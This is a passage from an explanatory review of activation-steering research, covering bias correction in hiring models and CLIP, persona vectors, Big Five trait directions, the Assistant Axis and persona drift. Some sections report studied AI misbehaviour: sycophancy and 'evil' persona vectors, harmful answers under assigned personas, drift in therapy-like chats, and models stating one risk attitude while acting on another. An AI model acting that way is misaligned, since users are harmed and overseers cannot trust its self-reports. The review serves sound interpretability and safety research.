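The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rate is the share of all candidates the model would interview.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Acceptance with short prompts | Acceptance with realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
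| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Gemma-2 27B is the best evidence that the edit can be precise, since it lost most of its bias while its test score and acceptance rate barely changed. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit lowered the MMLU score by 3.7 points and raised the acceptance rate by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't fully explain the Gemma-3 12B result. Closing a 12-point racial gap by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The total is less than 13.5, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

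The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that only sends prompts to a commercial model can't use it. The tests were also simpler than real hiring. Most prompts had no detailed job description, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders.

### Using the model's own answers as labels

Karvonen and Marks needed texts labelled by group to find their directions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used the model's own answers instead. They gave eight open models sentences containing words associated with one gender and asked which gender each sentence described. The score of a sentence is

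s = P(female words) − P(male words)

where each P is the probability that the model's next word is in a list such as "she", "woman" and "feminine". Sentences above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male and the rest as neutral. If n is the average activation for neutral sentences, the female vector is

f = Σ s(h − n) / Σ s

summed over the female sentences. A sentence with a score of 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.3. Cyberey and colleagues computed a male vector in the same way, scaled both to length 1 and subtracted the male one from the female one. They then edited activations along the resulting direction, scaled to a unit vector v:

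h′ = h + λ(h · v)v

Setting λ = −1 makes the projection zero. The edit was applied at only one layer, the one where the sign of the projection best matched the sign of the score.

The table compares this weighted direction with an ordinary mean difference. The bias is the root mean square of the scores, so a bias of zero means the model always gives female and male words the same probability.

| Model | Before | Mean difference | Weighted direction |
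|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted direction did better in six of the eight models, in some by a wide margin. But the measure treats every gendered answer as bias, and about half of the dataset kept the words that state a person's gender. If a sentence is about "a woman" and the model correctly answers "female", the score is close to 1. An edit that brings the average near zero, as in Mistral-Nemo, has therefore also stopped the model from reporting gender when the text states it. The experiment shows that the direction controls gendered answers, but not that the edit removes only stereotypes.

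Cyberey and colleagues also tested the direction on a different task, in which Qwen-1.8B filled in a pronoun in sentences about people at work. The projections onto the direction had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for "she" over "he", but most of them were on the female side of zero, even for sentences where the model preferred "he". Moving every projection to zero therefore corrected the male-leaning sentences too little, and a stronger edit with λ = −1.5 didn't help.

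The edit worked better after they subtracted the average activation of a third of the new sentences. Like the midpoint edit, this replaces zero with a reference point from the data. With this adjustment and λ = −2, which reverses the sign of the projection, the model's preferences were a mirror image of the originals. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, since merely damaging the activations would not make sentences that leaned towards "he" lean towards "she".

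The adjusted edit also narrowed the gaps between women's and men's names when the researchers gave the same model a first name and asked what the person did for a living. Before the edit, the largest gaps in healthcare were for "nurse" and "doctor".

### Stories and other open-ended text

Choosing between "Yes" and "No" or between two pronouns is easier to control than free writing. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, had Llama-3.1-8B continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and used a larger model to classify the person in each continuation as female, male or neutral. With 60 continuations for each of 14 professions, they computed

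bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

and measured polarisation, which is how far the professions' scores spread around their average on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed a gender direction from word pairs such as woman–man and set the projection on it to zero at every layer and token. Polarisation fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The same edit also substantially reduced bias in bedtime stories about people in these professions.

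Cyberey and colleagues edited a single layer and only halved the bias of the same Llama model. The measures differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but later layers may restore some of the gender signal from parts of the activation that a single edit doesn't change. Zero also seems to be a safe enough target in Llama-3.1-8B, as it was in two of Karvonen and Marks's four models.

Bouchouchi and colleagues count a model as unbiased if it writes about women and men equally often or if it always writes neutral continuations. Their prompts also leave gender open, so their results don't show whether the edited model would still write "she" about a friend's mother. It might not, because Limisiewicz and colleagues weakened factual gender in Llama models even when they tried to remove only stereotypical gender.

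### Why some directions transfer and others don't

Karvonen and Marks derived a race direction from short scenarios, and it worked on real CVs. Nguyen and Tan (2025) were less successful with two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They looked for race with Distributed Alignment Search, which learns which part of two applicants' activations to swap so that the model's decision changes as if the applicants had swapped race. This part is a subspace, which can span several directions. To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's component in the race subspace with an average.

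They then tested whether a subspace learned from university admissions would reduce bias in hiring. In Gemma, it reduced the bias score by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they transferred a subspace between prompts that state race and prompts that only imply it, the edit did no better than a control that averaged the whole activation. In Llama, the transferred subspaces did not meaningfully reduce bias. Nguyen and Tan concluded that race representations are specific to each type of decision and that developers will probably have to tailor their corrections.

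These findings don't necessarily contradict Karvonen and Marks's. The two studies used models of very different sizes, and Karvonen and Marks edited every layer. They also averaged over 116 scenarios, whereas Nguyen and Tan fitted a subspace to one kind of decision. Suppose that the difference between groups in each scenario is the sum of a part of size 1 shared by all scenarios and a part of size 0.8 specific to that scenario, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. A direction from one scenario would have a cosine of 0.61 with a direction from another and 0.78 with the shared part. The average over 116 scenarios would have a cosine of 0.997 with the shared part, because the specific parts mostly cancel.

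Karvonen and Marks's scenarios also included hiring decisions, so their test is stronger evidence of transfer to more realistic prompts than of transfer to a new kind of decision. The best way to find out which difference matters would be to compute mean differences from admissions prompts alone in one of their larger models and test them on hiring.

Nguyen and Tan also point out that reducing bias is easier than controlling race. Disturbing part of the race subspace can be enough to make a model treat two groups more alike, but making it treat a Black applicant exactly like a white one requires nearly the right subspace. A drop in bias alone is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found how a model represents race. Gemma-2 27B's acceptance rate barely changed, which makes it less likely that the edit merely disrupted that model. A comparison with equally large edits in random directions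 would strengthen the case.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

A probe's weights and the mean difference can point in different directions simply because some numbers in an activation are noisier than others. Take the earlier example, where the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations within each group are 2 and 1, so the variances are 4 and 1. Assume that the two numbers vary independently. The first number differs more between the groups, but it is also much noisier. The best linear probe therefore divides each difference by its variance:

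(2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), which points along (1, 2)

The probe gives most weight to the second number because it is more reliable. But to move an activation from one group towards the other, one should change the first number more, because the groups differ most there.

The table compares the two directions with the whitened one from the midpoint edit. Separation is the distance between the groups' average projections, divided by the standard deviation of the projections within a group. The next column shows how far a push of length 1 moves an activation along the line between the group averages. The last shows how much of the original distance between the averages remains after neutralising.

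| Direction | Separation | Movement towards the other group | Distance left after neutralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (1, 2) | 1.41 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Whitened difference, (1, 1) | 1.34 | 0.95 | 32% |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0% |

In this example, neutralising the best probe leaves more than half the distance between the groups. With thousands of numbers, the probe and the mean difference can differ much more.

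Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these extremes in three models from different families with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, not gender. If Δ is the mean difference and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups, their directions have the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. In the example above, λ = 0 gives the best probe. As λ grows, the original variances matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

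Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance. A random example with the property then scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which puts the direction much closer to the mean difference. The pattern held for both concepts in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers repeated the test at other layers.

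Using the wrong direction weakened steering by varying amounts. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mean difference. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering tests used matching texts.

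Gender may follow the same pattern, as Chen and colleagues' reading and control probes suggest. But they trained the two kinds of probe on different tokens, so testing gender along Sadeghi and Becker's range of directions would be more informative.

### When steering has the opposite effect

An edit that works on average can still fail in many individual cases. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, using a separate vector for each set. Steering made the desired answers more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

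Two properties of the examples used to compute a steering vector predicted how reliable it would be. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose that two pairs differ by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and two other pairs by (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both averages are (1, 0), but each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with the average in the first case and only 0.32 in the second. The second average describes neither of its pairs well, and steering along it is less likely to work. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for desired and undesired answers overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of the behaviour.

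Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and no kind was clearly better. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. Yet for the same behaviour, the vectors' cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two directions can therefore have a low cosine and still work about equally well, so a low cosine between directions from two prompt frames doesn't prove that either will fail to transfer.

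Braun added a fixed vector instead of neutralising a trait, so the one-third figure doesn't apply directly to the hiring experiments, though the same concern applies. Karvonen and Marks measured the difference in average interview rates, which can be close to zero even if the name still changes the decision for many individual candidates. If a white name turns a rejection into an interview for 5% of CVs and a Black name does so for another 5%, the gap is zero, but 10% of the decisions still depend on the name. Measuring the share of CVs whose result changes with the name would show whether the edit had stopped names from affecting the model's decisions.

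### Gender and age in an image model

Researchers have also edited image models by changing the parts of the network that add to the activation along a direction. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined CLIP, which represents images and texts in the same space and can therefore classify a photograph by finding the closest description. Its vision encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. A head gathers information from different parts of the image and adds the result to the activation.

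Yasser and colleagues used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. Because the model represents images and text in the same space, they could take directions for gender and age from phrases such as "woman" and "older person". They looked for heads whose output for an occupation aligned with one of these directions. They then replaced each selected head's output with its average over all photographs, so the head contributed the same vector to every image.

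The four heads selected for gender, out of 384, were all in the last three layers. Bias was measured with Cramér's V, which is 0 if predictions for people in the same occupation don't depend on gender and 1 if the dependence is as strong as possible. Averaging the four heads reduced V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Averaging random sets of four heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

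The overall reduction was small, but the effect on photographs of doctors was large:

| Doctors in the photographs | Classified as doctor | Classified as nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.4% → 29.6% | 78.2% → 55.3% |
| Men | 37.2% → 38.3% | 39.4% → 36.7% |

A single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in V for doctors. The edit also lowered accuracy on photographs of nurses by 5.4 points. The model had been identifying some nurses correctly partly because it associated women with nursing. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding bias rather than for correcting it.

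They also chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs they used for the results, then keeping the one that most reduced V without lowering accuracy. This probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The random sets were not tuned this way, but the drop in V was almost ten times the typical variation between them.

For age, the same procedure selected three heads, but averaging them reduced V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and the edit didn't improve recognition of the older ones. The researchers suggest that age bias is spread across more of CLIP than gender bias is, but they also say their text phrases may be worse at finding the heads that matter for age. There was less age bias to remove, with significant differences in 7 occupations compared with 19 for gender. The sample also included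 only 29 older guards.

If many heads contribute to age, it might work better to neutralise an age direction in the activation after all the heads have added to it. This avoids the need to find the individual heads, but it would still require the right direction.

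## Are personality traits and characters represented as directions?

Gender and age are traits of a language model's users and of the people described in the text it processes. Personality traits can also describe the model's own output. A model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it can continue a pirate's speech or a lawyer's letter. Its developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Here, a model's personality means a pattern in its responses that depends on its persona, the character it is playing. A claim that a model is agreeable therefore means little unless it specifies the persona, such as the default assistant or a nurse.

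Psychologists often describe people by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Researchers have given models the questionnaires used to measure these traits in people. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) object in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that small changes in wording can shift the scores, and that the answers may reflect a role rather than a lasting disposition. If each trait were a direction, researchers could measure it from the model's activations instead.

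### Computing a persona vector

Many later studies find trait directions with a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Chen and colleagues applied it to undesirable traits such as sycophancy (flattering the user), hallucination (making things up) and "evil".

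Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed this method for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. They described the trait as responses that emphasise benefiting others, often at a cost to the speaker.
2. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas, and put instructions in front of each one. Five instructions encouraged altruism and five discouraged it. (Runjin Chen and colleagues put such instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation.)
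3. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one less than 50.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer. The mean difference between the altruistic answers and their partners is the persona vector.

The third step matters because a model may ignore an instruction to be selfish. Without the scores, the vector could reflect a difference in instructions rather than in behaviour.

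Researchers mainly use the vector to monitor how strongly the model is expressing the trait, by projecting the model's activations onto it, and to steer the model. They also use persona vectors to counteract personality changes caused by further training and to find the training data responsible.

Sun and Zhang tested both uses in six economic games. Instructions that encouraged altruism led to higher projections and answers that the judge rated more altruistic. Instructions that encouraged self-interest made little difference compared with no instruction. Either the model was self-interested by default, or the vector measures altruism but not selfishness.

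Steering changed the model's decisions as well as its wording. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. With steering, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer instead of 0.02 times.

Steering in the opposite direction was less effective. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but a stronger push made it offer more money in two of the games. Runjin Chen and colleagues had also found that steering towards a trait is easier than steering away from it. If altruism and selfishness were opposite ends of one direction, steering either way should work about equally well, at least until the push is strong enough to damage the text.

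*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models. In one of them, steering raised scores by an average of 42.3 points for "hyperbolic" and 40.8 for "impolite", but slightly lowered them for "respectful" and "dependable". The simplest explanation is that the default assistant is already respectful, so pushing it further has little effect. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a model has no direction for a trait.

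Ma and colleagues use the same kind of vector to measure the default persona. They compute average activations with a prompt that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one, and call these h₊, h₋ and h₀. The neutral prompt's position between the other two is

c = [(h₀ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋)] / [(h₊ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋)]

If a judge gives the two extremes scores of 20 and 90 and c is 0.6, the model's trait score is 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. Ma and colleagues report that these scores change much less with the wording of the prompt than questionnaire scores do. But even a stable score is accurate only if behaviour changes steadily between the two role-played extremes, and Sun and Zhang's results for negative steering are a reason to doubt that.

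### Big Five directions in 15 models

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. For example, it disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" when answering as Tony Soprano but strongly agreed when answering as Logan Roy. They used the answers to score each character on every trait and the explanations as a description of the character.

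The researchers then put each description in a prompt, asked the model ten questions from another dataset and recorded the activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression to predict the score from the average. They used the regression's weights as the trait's direction.

These directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with high and low values of each trait, especially in the middle to late layers. This shows that the directions work beyond the original questionnaire, though the adjectives are close in meaning to its items.

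To test steering, Frising and Balcells had the model choose the five statements that best described it from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering along the best extraversion direction shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect. Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers.

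Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, had more success with open-ended answers in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They generated 500 first-person statements expressing each trait and 500 expressing its opposite, and computed the mean difference between the activations for the two sets. They then asked the models what they would do in situations such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog.

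Steering made 11 of the 14 models express the intended trait more strongly than an established prompting method did, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two worked better than either alone in 13 models. The effect grew almost in proportion to the steering strength, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

The two studies steered differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Frising and Balcells changed only the activation of the prompt's last token and found that strengths above 0.4 produced gibberish. Blas and colleagues changed the activation of every token in the answer and increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent. They also used mean differences, which often steer better than regression weights, as the previous section explained.

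However, Blas and colleagues may have overestimated their success. The classifier that scored the answers was trained on the same statements they used to compute the vectors, so it may have given high scores to answers that merely resembled those statements.

Blas and colleagues also give an example of a misleading probe. In one set-up, they asked the model whether a statement described it and supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" before recording the activations. Probes trained on these activations classified the test examples perfectly for every trait, layer and model. When the researchers used the statements without the yes-or-no question, probes were perfect in only 0.6% of cases. They attribute the perfect scores to the words "Yes" and "No", which are much easier to detect than a personality trait.

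### Are the Big Five directions independent?

Frising and Balcells found that their directions for different traits were nearly orthogonal (perpendicular). If two trait directions are orthogonal, steering along one doesn't change the projection on the other, so a developer could set each trait separately.

Other researchers have found that the directions for different traits are not fully independent. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim studied steering vectors in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B. Their preprint describes the traits as lying in a "slightly coupled subspace", while the abstract of the published version reports "substantial geometric dependence". *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that some trait directions overlap, such as those for agreeableness and openness. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had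 a correlation of 0.601.

Human personality traits are also correlated with each other. Among 94 people in *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion had a correlation of −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness. A model could still represent correlated traits as directions that don't overlap, just as a spreadsheet can store height and weight in separate columns even though they are correlated.

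Correlations in the data can make directions seem to overlap even if the model stores the traits separately. Suppose that a model records agreeableness on its first number and conscientiousness on its second, and that the two traits have a correlation of 0.5 among the characters in the dataset. Characters who are 2 points above average on one trait are then, on average, 1 point above average on the other. The mean differences between high-scoring and low-scoring characters are

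- agreeableness: along (1, 0.5)
- conscientiousness: along (0.5, 1)

The cosine between these directions is (0.5 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.8, although the model stores the traits along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A regression on the individual characters could recover the perpendicular directions, because some characters are high on one trait and low on the other.

This doesn't explain why Frising and Balcells found so little overlap, because they averaged all characters with the same score before fitting the regression. In the example, the averages for agreeableness all lie on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the regression can no longer separate the effects of the two numbers, and the standard solution again points along (1, 0.5).

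Noise may partly explain this result. Ten questionnaire items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so the regression for each trait had at most 41 average activations per question, each with 8,192 numbers. With so little data, the regression can easily fit peculiarities of the few characters with extreme scores. These peculiarities differ from trait to trait, which would make the directions nearly perpendicular, like random ones. The traits of Frising and Balcells's characters may also have been less correlated than the traits in other studies' texts.

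Prompts can create overlap between trait vectors in another way. A model told to be disagreeable and a model told to be careless may both write like a generally unpleasant or unhelpful character. Suppose each trait vector is the sum of a component of length 1 for the trait itself and a shared component of length 0.7 for being a good assistant, with all the components perpendicular to each other. Any two of these vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.49 / 1.49 ≈ 0.33.

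Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, provide evidence that directions for different traits share a general component. They used eight traits based on Carl Jung's theory of personality, which has much weaker support than the Big Five. They computed directions for pairs of traits from characters with high or low combined scores, then tried to reconstruct each one as a weighted sum of two single-trait directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, if the original direction has length 1, the remainder had an average length of 0.38 with the two matching traits, 0.77 with unrelated traits and 1.00 with random vectors. Unrelated traits left a smaller remainder than random vectors, so their directions evidently have something in common.

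*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that removing this common part by making the directions strictly orthogonal substantially weakened steering. Expressing a trait convincingly may require some of the common part.

Park and colleagues showed, for the linear representation hypothesis in general, that a model's outputs don't determine the angles between its directions, so a better test of independence is to steer one trait and measure the others. When *PERSONA* steered a model to be more nervous, its "nervous" score rose by 83.8 points and its "careless" score by only 15.4, a much smaller effect on the second trait than one might expect from the correlation of 0.601. But Zai and colleagues, discussing Bhandari and colleagues' results, say that even orthogonal vectors don't guarantee independent behaviour, because later layers can mix the traits again.

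Combining several vectors makes the problem worse. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) therefore computes each new vector from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Without this step, the model was much less likely to show all the intended traits at once.

Blas and colleagues also found that steering one Big Five trait changed others. These changes didn't follow the "Big Two" grouping the researchers expected from human psychology, in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness.

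The studies of the Big Five therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. Vectors from prompts and role-play probably overlap, but neither this overlap nor near-orthogonal regression weights show how the model stores the traits.

### The Assistant Axis

A shared component for being a good assistant would be easier to find by comparing whole characters than by comparing traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role with five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

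A judge model removed the answers that didn't play the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then ran principal component analysis on these vectors.

Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance between roles. The first component was very similar in all three models, and its ordering of the roles correlated above 0.92 between them. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The other components were harder to interpret and varied more between models.

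Lu and colleagues next placed the default assistant on each component, using a scale from 0 for the role at one extreme to 1 for the role at the other. Of the first ten components, the assistant was near an extreme only on the first, where it was 0.03 from the end. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. This result is more convincing because they computed the components without using the default assistant.

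For their other experiments, they defined the Assistant Axis as a mean difference:

v = μ(default assistant) − μ(fully played roles)

At the middle layer, this vector had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first component in every model.

Steering along the axis changed how likely the models were to stop identifying as assistants. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in the same direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

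Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona. Steering along the axis towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, mostly by making the models give harmless answers rather than refuse.

### Drift in conversations

Models can also move away from the assistant end without being told to play a role. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

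Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but their regression results suggest that the model mostly responds to what the user has just written, rather than gradually losing its character. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A user who returned to questions about code might therefore restore the assistant's character, although the study didn't test this.

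The further the model moved from its assistant character along this axis, the more likely it was to give harmful answers (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But the axis measures distance from the assistant, not how harmful a character is. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gave more harmful answers when it played a demon.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection on the axis, using a unit vector v:

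h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

With a minimum of τ = 5, an activation that projects to 3 moves up to 5, while one that projects to 8 stays the same. The midpoint edit for race and gender instead moves every activation to one value. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average for the default assistant and applied this minimum in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

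### The axis before assistant training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the Assistant Axis already exists in base models.

They gave the base version of Gemma the role-played answers that the finished assistant model had written, and repeated the analysis. The principal components were nearly identical to the assistant model's. This shows that the base model represents the differences between these characters, but not that it would produce the same characters itself. Both models processed the same texts, and a bard's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary, tone and content, so any good language model should separate them.

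The steering test is more informative. The researchers took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. They then had the base models continue phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", generating 400 continuations for each combination of phrase and steering strength.

Steering towards the assistant made both base models write more about supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and less about religious or spiritual purposes. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, while Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness.

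The base models already responded to this direction in a related way, so assistant training didn't have to create it from nothing. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that the assistant inherits much of its character from helpful people in the pretraining text. Later training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

But the experiment doesn't show that the base model plays the assistant by default, or that this axis is the main difference between the characters it would write on its own. It also doesn't identify the texts responsible, which could be descriptions of therapists and consultants, as Lu and colleagues suggest, or conversations with earlier chatbots in the pretraining data. Researchers would have to remove one kind of text, train a new base model and repeat the test to find out.

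The result also concerns two stages of the same model, with the second starting from the first's weights. It doesn't show whether a trait would pass to a separate model trained only on the first model's answers.

### From questionnaire answers to behaviour

Many of these studies measure personality by what a model writes about itself. Even Blas and colleagues, who used open-ended situations, asked the model what it *would* do. A vector that raises a model's extraversion score therefore does not necessarily make the model more extraverted. Zai and colleagues, who also used a questionnaire, say that higher scores only show that the model reports a trait more strongly.

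In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the inference directly in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the models' self-reports on two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities, with their behaviour in two games. In one game, the player turns over cards to win points, but each card risks a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst.

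They computed steering vectors from four kinds of material: instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, the model's own choices in a game, descriptions of people who take risks, and Big Five profiles that never mention risk. They added the same vectors at the same strength when the model answered a questionnaire and when it played a game. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the standard deviation of the effects from adding random directions, and they counted only effects above 3.5 as real.

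| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with vectors from the two kinds of personality description changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and their behaviour in none of 40. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern. The models described themselves as more willing to take risks but didn't take more risks.

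Vectors derived from the model's own choices, by contrast, changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but only 7% of the effect remained in the other game. This suggests that they controlled something specific, such as how many cards to turn over, rather than a general taste for risk.

Vectors derived from instructions for the game seemed to affect both self-reports and behaviour. But after Kocielnik and colleagues removed shortcuts from these vectors, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained. The vectors that changed behaviour were otherwise nearly orthogonal to the ones that changed self-reports. When the researchers combined one of each and reversed the sign of one, the model reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of the combinations they tried.

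By contrast, Sun and Zhang's altruism vector did change how much money a model gave away. One likely reason for the difference is that their vector came from answers to dilemmas about topics such as giving to charity, which are close to the decision in the Dictator Game. The Big Five profiles have no such connection to the tasks with cards or balloons. Sun and Zhang also report no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of their effect is specific to altruism.

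Their other results support the warning about self-reports. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only half. Steering with a forgiveness vector raised the ratings but made some decisions less forgiving. In a game with a player who had previously betrayed it, the model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

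So, at least for risk-taking in these four models, we cannot infer a trait from questionnaire answers. The inference would be stronger if the same vector changed decisions in several unrelated tasks, had a larger effect than random directions, and did not rely on shortcuts such as favoring larger numbers. None of the Big Five studies discussed here has shown this.

### Who has the trait?

Even if a vector passed this test, it would be unclear whether the trait belonged to the model or to a character it was playing. Llama 3.3 70B can represent both Tony Soprano and Logan Roy, so a direction for agreeableness in its activations doesn't make the model agreeable. The direction shows which characters the model can distinguish, and the projection onto it at a given moment shows, at best, which one the model is playing.

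In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss the related question of which entity would have a chatbot's beliefs or desires, if it makes sense to attribute any to it, even as a useful fiction. The model, as a fixed set of weights, is a poor candidate because it behaves so differently in different contexts. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, since it may serve many conversations at once and share each one with other computers. Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation.

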